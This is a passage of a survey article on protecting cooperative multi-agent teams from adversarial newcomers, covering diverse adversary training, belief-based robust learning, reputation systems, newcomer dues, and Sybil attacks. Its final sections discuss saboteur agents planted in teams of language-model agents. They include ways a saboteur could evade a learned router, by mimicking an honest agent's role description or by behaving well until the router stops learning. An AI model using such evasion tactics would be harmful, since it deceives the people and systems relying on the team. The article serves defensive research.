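|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 92.8% | 78.8% | 26.7% |
| One adversary | 96.4% | 84.3% | 56.1% |
| Population without a diversity term | 98.1% | 87.3% | 64.1% |
| ROMANCE | 97.9% | 89.1% | 81.6% |

ROMANCE did significantly better than the ordinary population against unseen trained attackers in four of six scenarios, with no significant difference in the other two. However, those attackers came from further runs of ROMANCE itself, so they probably resembled the attackers in its training more than those in the other methods' training.

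A different approach adds one adversary at a time. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes methods that repeatedly find the best attack on the current learner, add it to the pool, and work out new probabilities for using the pool's members. In the payoff matrix, this would go as follows:

1. The pool contains only a1, so the team uses r1.
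2. The best attack on r1 is a3, which joins the pool. If the team can choose at random, its best plan is now to use r3 80% of the time and r2 the rest, which guarantees an average of 4.4 against a1 and a3.
3. The best attack on this plan is a2, which holds the team to 4.2. With a2 in the pool, the team uses r2 only a sixth of the time, and its guarantee against all three is about 4.3.

The method finds a3 immediately because it searches for harm rather than variety. It also uses a2, which seemed redundant when the team had to choose a single response.

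### Diverse partners

Far more research has gone into diverse partners than into diverse adversaries. Rahman and colleagues tested best-response diversity in a game where two agents must meet in the same corner of a grid. Some earlier methods produced several teammates that took different paths to the same corner. Best-response diversity produced one teammate for each corner, so the learner had to learn to follow its partner to any of them. Learners trained this way did significantly better with unseen teammates than learners trained with the earlier methods, both in this game and in a version of foraging, but they did worse in a cooking game with hand-written teammates that could do only part of the job.

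Adversarial diversity takes a similar approach. A 2023 method by Cui and colleagues applied it to Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate but can't see their own cards. Such methods look for policies that play well with copies of themselves and badly with one another. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives the objective for $m$ policies as

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( U(\pi_i, \pi_i) - \frac{\lambda}{m-1} \sum_{j \ne i} U(\pi_i, \pi_j) \right) ,$$

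where $U$ is the return of a pair and $\lambda$, set to 0.25 in the experiments, is the weight on incompatibility. On its own, this objective has an easy but unhelpful solution. A policy could start each game with a secret signal and play to lose whenever its partner failed to return it. To prevent this, the 2025 paper requires every policy to be a best response to some partner, which rules out throwing a game for no gain.

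"Adversarial" therefore describes how these policies are trained, not their goals. A partner that always goes to the left corner is incompatible with one that always goes to the right, but a learner that follows it gets the full reward. An adversary that saw the learner following it to the left could switch to the right. The test sets also reflect this difference, because Rahman and colleagues include only teammates with whom some learner could achieve a reasonable return. This may exclude the most harmful adversaries.

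Two papers from October 2026 describe partner diversity in new ways. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, have a language model write descriptions of different ways to play a game and then turn each description into a program. They measure diversity by converting the descriptions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and averaging the distances between them:

$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k<\ell} \sqrt{2\left(1 - e_k^\top e_\ell\right)} ,$$

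where $e_k$ is the embedding of description $k$, scaled to length 1. Teiletche and colleagues argue that measures based on movement would count two cooks as different if they walked different routes while both only carried onions.

Their learners had the highest average reward with unseen partners in all four test games, though in two of them the lead over the next best method was within the variation between runs. In the cooking game Overcooked, learners trained with one or two kinds of partner failed completely with at least one unseen partner. With three or more kinds, the average reward with the worst partner rose to as much as 39.

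For adversaries, distances between descriptions could be misleading. "Blocks the north road" and "blocks the south road" are almost the same sentence but need opposite responses. POPGEN also selects descriptions partly for realism, judged by whether a real player might plausibly play that way. This test could remove saboteurs, depending on how the language model interprets it.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) varies what partners are able to do. Some partners follow one fixed convention, while others can adapt to several conventions but not all. A learner trained with both kinds tries to move its partner to a better convention and gives up if the partner can't follow. In a repeated matching game, it tried for three to six steps to move a partner that would not change, whereas most other methods adapted to that partner within one to three.

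When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay gained 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and lost up to 5% with fixed ones. The losses were sometimes larger, as in one version of a manufacturing game, where the better variant of ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners and the best other method scored 81.3. These partners are limited but honest, whereas an adversary could pretend to be adaptable for as long as the learner kept trying to get it to adapt.

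### Testing coverage

The simplest test of a training set is to keep some adversaries out of it and see how the learner does against them. How much this test shows depends on where the held-out adversaries come from. Those from another run of the same method are the easiest to get, but they are likely to miss the same strategies as the training set. Teiletche and colleagues used a stricter test, with hand-written partners that they kept hidden from the language models.

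If a learner copes with 20 held-out adversaries drawn independently from one source, we can be 95% confident that it would fail against fewer than 14% of adversaries from that source. But if the source only produces adversaries like a1 and a2, a learner that uses r1 will cope with any number of them.

A good score may also mean that the adversaries were weak, as Vinitsky and colleagues warn. The robot-security study has a useful check for this. For every version of its attackers and defences, it runs one episode with neither, one with only the defence, five with only an attack, and fifteen with both. If an attack does no harm even without the defence, surviving it is little evidence that the defence works.

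The second test is to freeze the finished learner and train a fresh adversary against it, as in the attacks on Go programs. This can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. In the payoff matrix, an adversary that could try everything against r1 would find a3. An adversary that improves in small steps might move from a1 to a2, which lowers the team's payoff from 8 to 7, and stop there if nothing close to a2 did more damage. Training several fresh adversaries from different starting points makes finding a3 more likely.

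A search can also look for many weaknesses at once. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2023) searched for varied situations that are difficult for TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football. It used regret to measure how vulnerable TiZero was in each situation, and found important tactical errors. *Rational Policy Gradient* also uses regret to train an adversary against a fixed victim. The benchmark is the return that a second learner gets in the victim's place.

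Failing either test shows that the learner has a weakness, but passing doesn't prove coverage, because the held-out set may have been too narrow or the search too weak. Both tests are also limited to the actions and knowledge that the experimenter gave the adversaries. A defender that withstands every attack in the original network game may still fail against an attacker that can flood machines with traffic. By contrast, the three-by-three matrix lists every possible adversary, so it is easy to check them all.

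### Variety, frequency and number

How varied the adversaries are, how often they enter and how many are present at once are separate choices. For example, Vinitsky and colleagues trained a pool of up to eleven adversaries but included only one in each episode.

As with the open and guarded plans in the last section, the best choice depends on how common each adversary is. Suppose every adversary is either a1 or a3. The response with the highest average payoff is r1 when a3 makes up less than 43% of them, r3 from 43% to 60%, and r2 above 60%. A designer who samples evenly from a pool also fixes these shares, as with GPL's training partners. Sriraman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by choosing a convention at random, then a partner that follows it. This improved returns by up to 40% in a test where some conventions were heavily overrepresented. The same method could stop a1 and a2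 from outweighing a3 if the designer first grouped the adversaries by best response.

An experimenter can also vary how often an attack occurs without changing the attacker. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) switches one attacker on and off, periodically or at random. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of attacks per episode, after training their team with up to eight. Against unseen attackers, the team won 89.9% of games with six attacks allowed and 41.5% with 14. A team trained with the ordinary population won 81.7% and 14.0%. Training with varied attackers helped at both levels, but did not make up for the larger number of attacks.

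Several adversaries can also do things together that none could do alone. If one saboteur blocks either the north road or the south road, the robots can take the other, but two saboteurs can block both at once. Two that both block the north road do no more harm than one. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a coordinated attack that first targets one agent and then the teammates that come to its aid. Teams trained against attacks on one agent at a time remained vulnerable to it, because they had learned to send help.

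Testing every combination of adversaries soon becomes impractical. With three types of adversary and at most two present at once, there are nine possible groups, including pairs of the same type. With ten types and at most three present, there are 285, not counting differences in when each adversary enters.

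## What protects a group from adversarial entrants, and at what cost?

Even after highly varied training, a team must decide how much to rely on a newly arrived robot. It can watch the robot, ask others about it, or require something from it before sharing anything valuable, but each of these safeguards also burdens cooperative entrants.

### Training with a belief about each teammate

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, train teams in which any member might be an adversary. ("Byzantine" is a computing term for parts of a system that may fail in any way, including the most harmful one.) In each episode, agent $i$ has a hidden type $\theta^i$, which is 0 if the agent cooperates and 1 if an adversary has taken over its actions. The other agents have to work out the type from its behaviour. Each of them looks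 for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\left[ \min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s) \right] ,$$

where $H$ is the history the agent has seen, $p(\theta \mid H)$ is its current belief about everyone's types, $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy and $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected return from state $s$. The agent averages over who the adversary might be, but assumes that whoever it is will do its worst. Earlier methods kept the starting belief $p(\theta)$ throughout.

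Suppose robot 1 works with robots 2 and 3, and an adversary may have hijacked one of them. A cooperative robot stays at its assigned fire 90% of the time and a hijacked one 30% of the time. Robot 1 twice sees robot 2 stay and robot 3 leave. Its belief changes as follows:

| Who is hijacked | Starting belief | Chance of what robot 1 sees each time | After one observation | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
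| Nobody | 80% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 52% | 14% |
| Robot 2 | 10% | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Robot 3 | 10% | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 46% | 86% |

Robot 1 initially assigns robots 2 and 3 each a 0.84 probability of staying. After two observations, the probabilities are 0.90 for robot 2 and 0.39 for robot 3, so robot 1 should fight large fires with robot 2. Without this update, it would treat the two alike.

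This calculation requires the other agents' policies, which a robot in the field doesn't have. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the belief from the history. During training, the program has access to the adversary's identity and can use it to correct the network's estimates. The program also updates the adversary faster than the team, so the team nearly always faces an adversary that has already adapted to it.

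The researchers tested the method in a simple matrix game, in level-based foraging, and in StarCraft II with four marines against three. They froze each trained team and trained a new adversary to control one of its members, repeating this for every member. In all three games, the team came close to the highest reward possible under attack and did as well as a team with access to the true types. Without an adversary, it did about as well as an ordinary MAPPO team. Its average reward under a range of disturbances, including random teammates and noisy observations, was higher than the other methods' by about 6% in the two simpler games and 25% in StarCraft.

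Another method differed only in having no belief. In StarCraft, an adversary fooled the team using this method by advancing as if to help. Two damaged marines retreated, leaving a third exposed, and the enemy killed it. A policy with a good memory could in principle learn to detect this deception without an explicit belief, but the comparison suggests that having one makes it easier to learn. The StarCraft test was fairly easy, because the three loyal marines still matched the enemy in number.

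Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a policy based on updated beliefs does at least as well against the worst adversary as one based on the starting belief. The proof assumes that the belief converges to the truth, but this won't happen while a saboteur behaves exactly like a helper.

### What a fixed team leaves out

In this model, the team stays the same throughout an episode, only one member can be an adversary, and nobody's type changes. Li and colleagues regard extending it to several adversaries as straightforward. But assuming a single adversary affects robot 1's beliefs in the example, because evidence against robot 3 also helps to clear robot 2. If each robot had an independent 10% chance of being hijacked, robot 1 would still give robot 2 a 1.2% chance of being hijacked after two observations, six times the figure in the table. Two saboteurs could exploit the single-adversary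 assumption if one misbehaved openly to make the other look innocent.

The team also needs a starting belief about each entrant, and past arrivals may be a poor guide if adversaries respond to how the team treats newcomers.

The two types also don't cover a benign robot that behaves unusually. A robot from another maker might leave its fire 70% of the time because it has a small tank. Robot 1 would become 86% sure that this robot was an adversary and stop working with it, even though a short detour to refill might have made it useful. Adding a type for robots with small tanks would help only if robot 1 could see something that distinguishes them from adversaries, such as whether they go to the water point when they leave.

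Finally, the belief is attached to a robot's number. If the incumbents expel robot 3 and its owner sends it back with a new number, the belief starts again at 10%.

### Records and references

In a large open system, agents may meet only once, so they need evidence from other encounters. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, describe a method called FIRE that lets each agent judge others without a central authority. It uses four sources of evidence:

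- the agent's own experience;
- reports from witnesses, whom it finds by asking its acquaintances;
- rules about roles, such as trusting robots with the same owner;
- references that the other agent has collected from past partners and carries with it.

Ratings run from −1 to 1, and FIRE averages them with more weight on recent ones. In one of the paper's examples, a rating loses half its weight every five days. FIRE also gives each source $K$ a reliability $\rho_K$ between 0 and 1, which is higher when there are more recent ratings and they agree. It then combines the trust values $T_K$ into

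$$T = \frac{\sum_K W_K\, \rho_K\, T_K}{\sum_K W_K\, \rho_K} ,$$

where the user chooses the weights $W_K$. Suppose robot 1 has had one poor experience with a newcomer, which gives a trust value of −0.5 with a reliability of 0.2. The newcomer's references give 0.9 with a reliability of 0.6. With equal weights, the overall value is 0.55, so good references outweigh the bad experience.

An agent can choose which references to show, and Huynh and colleagues accept that these references will probably be too flattering. But references are available quickly. In a simulation with 100 service providers and 500 consumers, consumers that used references did better after five interactions than consumers relying on their own experience did after more than 100.

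Averaging ratings is a weak defence against an entrant that behaves well until it is trusted. FIRE doesn't weight ratings by how much was at stake, so if a robot earns a rating of 1 on each of ten days and then lets a forest burn on the eleventh, the rating of −1 lowers its average only to 0.67.

Conversely, an excellent provider that arrives late may wait a long time for its first customer because it has no record. In the simulation, a consumer chooses between the provider it trusts most and a random provider without ratings. It usually picks the option with the higher expected value, and it experiments less over time. If the trusted provider is worth 5 and the average provider 2, the chance of trying an unrated one might be 27% early on and 5% later.

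After each round of the simulation, some agents leave and new ones arrive. However, the providers are only good, ordinary, bad or erratic, and all agents report honestly, an assumption that Huynh and colleagues call unrealistic for open systems. The simulation therefore tests whether FIRE can find competent newcomers, not whether it can withstand adversaries.

### Shedding a bad record

This evidence is useful only if agents keep the same names. The auction site eBay, as Huynh and colleagues describe it, added up ratings of −1, 0 and 1 over six months, so a seller with a total of −8 could register again and start at 0. SPORAS, another reputation system they describe, removes the incentive to register again by giving newcomers the lowest possible score, but this means honest newcomers start with the same score as the worst cheats.

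Friedman and Resnick (2001) argue in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that some cost of this kind is unavoidable when new names are free. In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name, but any player can take a new name at no cost.

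If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous round. A cheater would gain 1 now and lose more later. When new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer and lose nothing.

The group could threaten to stop cooperating after a single defection. This works in theory, but one malicious player or one accidental defection would then end cooperation permanently. Penalising newcomers only after rounds in which somebody cheated would not work either, because in a large group somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

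Imposing dues on newcomers does work. The dues are that a newcomer cooperates when it meets an established player in good standing, even though the established player sometimes defects. On the fire line, the newcomer might share its water while the incumbent keeps its own. Friedman and Resnick give a real example from online trading of Magic cards, where the person without a reputation has to send a card first and hope the other reciprocates.

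In a large group where mistakes are rare, the dues have to be just high enough to cancel the gain from cheating:

1. If established players defect against newcomers with probability $q$, a newcomer earns $1 - 2q(1-\alpha)$ on average in its first round.
2. An established player earns $1 + q\alpha$, because it sometimes collects dues.
3. Changing names therefore costs $q(2-\alpha)$ in the next round, which a cheat reaches with probability $1-\alpha$.
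4. Cheating gains 1, so cheating doesn't pay if $q(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha) \ge 1$.

With 10% turnover, $q$ has to be about 0.58. A newcomer then earns −0.05 in its first round, compared with 1.06 for an established player. The average payoff over all players and rounds is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha} ,$$

so the group loses 5.3% of what full cooperation would earn. The loss is 1% if turnover is 2% and 11% if turnover is 20%.

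Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than one with dues, in which newcomers cooperate while established players defect against them. Established players must always expect enough more than newcomers to make changing names unattractive, and dues create this gap with the smallest total loss. Compared with mutual cooperation, dues leave the newcomer 2 worse off and the established player 1 better off, so the pair loses 1. If both defected, each would lose 1, so the pair would lose 2 and the newcomer would be penalized less. Friedman and Resnick therefore expect slow starts, in which newcomers begin with small tasks, to reduce total payoffs more than dues do.

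Players that leave early bear more of the burden. At 10% turnover, a typical player stays for ten rounds and recovers about half its dues from later newcomers, while a player that stays for one round recovers nothing.

Dues stop players who would cheat for profit, but a saboteur may willingly accept them in order to do harm. If it takes a new name every round and always defects, an established partner gets an average payoff of −0.42 against it, compared with −1 if the partner trusted every newcomer. Dues therefore reduce the damage but don't prevent it.

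### Fees and permanent identities

A group can also charge newcomers a fee. If it distributes the fees among its members, the total payoff doesn't fall, but members may stay only to collect their share, and newcomers who expect to leave soon won't recover what they paid.

A bigger difficulty is that a fee high enough to deter one entrant may be far too high for another. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a unit of money has a value of 1 to poor players and 0.01 to wealthy ones, and cheating gains a player a value of 1. With 10% turnover, a cheat has a 90% chance of staying long enough to need a new name, so the fee must be at least 111 units of money to deter a wealthy player. Poor players would then stay away, because they can't expect to earn more than 10 from the game. A fee small enough for them would not deter the wealthy. Similarly, a fee that deters a well-funded attacker may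 keep out a small company with an honest robot.

The alternative is to limit each person to one permanent name. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that checks a person's real identity and certifies a single pseudonym for each community. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a letter through an envelope lined with carbon paper. Members then cooperate with certified newcomers and refuse to cooperate with anyone else. In the model, this restores full cooperation, except when members punish mistakes, and excludes nobody for lack of money.

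It requires an intermediary that everyone trusts and a reliable way to check identities. Ford and Strauss suggest "pseudonym parties", where each person turns up in person to receive one online identity. This would be inconvenient for people who live far away. For robots, the identity would have to belong to the owner, since a manufacturer can build as many robots as it likes.

### One party with several identities

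An entrant can also enter under several names at once. Suppose five members share a reward of 100 equally, so each gets 20. If one of them enters under six names, the reward is split equally among ten names. That member receives 60 and the other four get 10 each, although nobody has done more work.

The second name alone raises the member's income from 20 to 33.3. A fee of 14 per name would make extra names unprofitable, but it would leave an honest newcomer with only 6 of its 20. Sharing the reward according to measured work would remove the incentive to hold extra names, with no need for a fee. The group would then have to solve the credit assignment problem, which is difficult when members come and go.

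Using multiple names also undermines reputation scores. If three honest partners rate a robot −1 and its owner rates it 1 under six names, its average rating is 0.33. Someone with multiple names can decide votes too, as in the online ballot stuffing that Ford and Strauss describe.

Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* named the attack in which one entrant poses as many. It proves that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a group can't rule the attack out except under assumptions too strong for a large open network. Suppose the group requires every identity to solve a computing puzzle at the same time. An attacker with six times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as six members, and making the puzzle harder would exclude that honest member before it reduced the attacker to one identity. If the group tests identities at different times, the attacker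 can reuse the same computer for each test and pass as any number of members.

Friedman and Resnick's dues don't solve this problem either. They penalize a player for abandoning a good name, but a patient attacker can build up six good names and keep them all.

### Teams of language models

Some recent tests put a saboteur into a group of language-model agents. *AnyMAC* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a router, a small trained network that selects which agent speaks next and which earlier answers that agent sees. The router can select an agent several times or not at all. The researchers trained it on 80 questions for each type of task, with a higher reward for sequences of agents that led to a correct final answer.

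The AnyMAC paper tests the effect of adding a malicious agent, which consistently gives wrong or distracting answers, to the pool of candidates. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, AnyMAC's accuracy fell by 1.3 points, while other methods lost up to 11. GPTSwarm and G-Designer, which also learn how to connect agents, lost about as little accuracy as AnyMAC. The protection therefore seems to come from learning whom to listen to rather than from AnyMAC's particular design.

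A saboteur that is always wrong is the easiest kind to learn to avoid. AnyMAC's router scores each candidate from its role description and the conversation so far, so a saboteur that copied an honest agent's description would probably get a similar score until it had answered. It could also answer well until the router had finished learning.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (February 2026), teams of four agents with no router discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. A saboteur had little effect on how the teams ranked survival items, but the teams also made poor use of experts. On five sets of difficult questions, they scored 6% to 41% less than they would have by always following a member with the right answer.

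Telling the teams who the expert was helped on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it raised their score from 28% to 36%, out of a possible 47.5%. But on a task about surviving on the moon, their ranking errors were about 82% larger than the expert's even with this information. Teams did worse relative to the expert as they grew from two to eight members, and when the non-experts proposed compromises instead of deferring.

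A simple average shows how the same habit could reduce the influence of both a saboteur and an expert. Suppose three agents rank an item third and a saboteur ranks it fifteenth. The average is sixth, so the saboteur moves the item only a quarter of the way to fifteenth. If three agents wrongly rank an item ninth and an expert correctly ranks it first, the average is seventh, so the expert also moves it only a quarter of the way to first. This is only an analogy, because the teams talked and voted instead of averaging.

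This protection depends on the saboteur being outnumbered. If the saboteur had six of ten places in the first example, the average would be about tenth.

The amount of harm in the two studies can't be compared, because the tasks, models and saboteurs differed. A consensus team gives even a highly skilled newcomer little more influence than anyone else. A router can give it more, but only after learning when its answers are useful, and training a new AnyMAC router takes about 1,000 attempts at the questions. The models were also old by the time of the 2026 study, whose sabotage tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. AnyMAC used a version of GPT-4 from 2023.

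### What each protection costs

| Protection | What it assumes | Which entrants it stops or limits | Cost to benign entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training with beliefs | One adversary, whose behaviour gives it away | Adversaries whose attacks resemble those in training | Lost cooperation if they behave unusually |
| Reputation | Lasting names and honest reports | Agents that are regularly unreliable | Delay until someone tries them |
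| Dues | A public record, and players who want to earn more | Cheats that would return under a new name | Poor treatment at first, worst for short stays |
| Entry fees | Entrants with similar means | Cheats for whom the fee exceeds the gain | Exclusion of those who can't pay |
| One permanent identity each | A trusted authority that can check identities | Owners who rejoin or hold several names | Delay, and exclusion of those who can't prove who they are |
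| Learned router | Practice with the agents or similar ones | Agents that are consistently wrong | Being passed over until the router learns their value |
| Consensus | A majority of honest members | A single member with extreme views | Lost influence for experts |

Only the reputation system was tested in a simulation with agents arriving during play, and that simulation included poor providers but no adversaries. Friedman and Resnick's model includes both arrivals and malicious players, but their results are proofs about equilibrium behavior. The robust teams, the router and the consensus teams were all tested against saboteurs, but only ones present from the start.

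Reputation and consensus both protect a group better when it can check identities. Reputation depends on agents keeping the same identity over time, and consensus fails if one owner can control most of the members. But a permanent identity alone does not prevent an attacker's first act of sabotage.

A fee or other burden imposed on all entrants can also raise the share of adversaries among those who join. Suppose five of every 100 entrants are adversaries, and a fee keeps out 40 benign entrants but only one adversary. The share of adversaries then rises from 5% to about 7%. The group meets fewer adversaries in total, which may matter more if one attack could destroy the system. But it has reason to be slightly more suspicious of each newcomer, and it loses the help of 40 benign entrants.

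A group can estimate the loss from delay. On the figures used earlier, the team loses 35 by keeping a benign entrant away from large fires for its first five visits. Suppose a saboteur would otherwise do 500 in damage, and half of all saboteurs give themselves away during those visits. The delay then prevents an average of 250 in damage per saboteur, so the team comes out ahead on average if more than about 12% of entrants are saboteurs. If every saboteur behaves well for all five visits, the delay prevents no damage.
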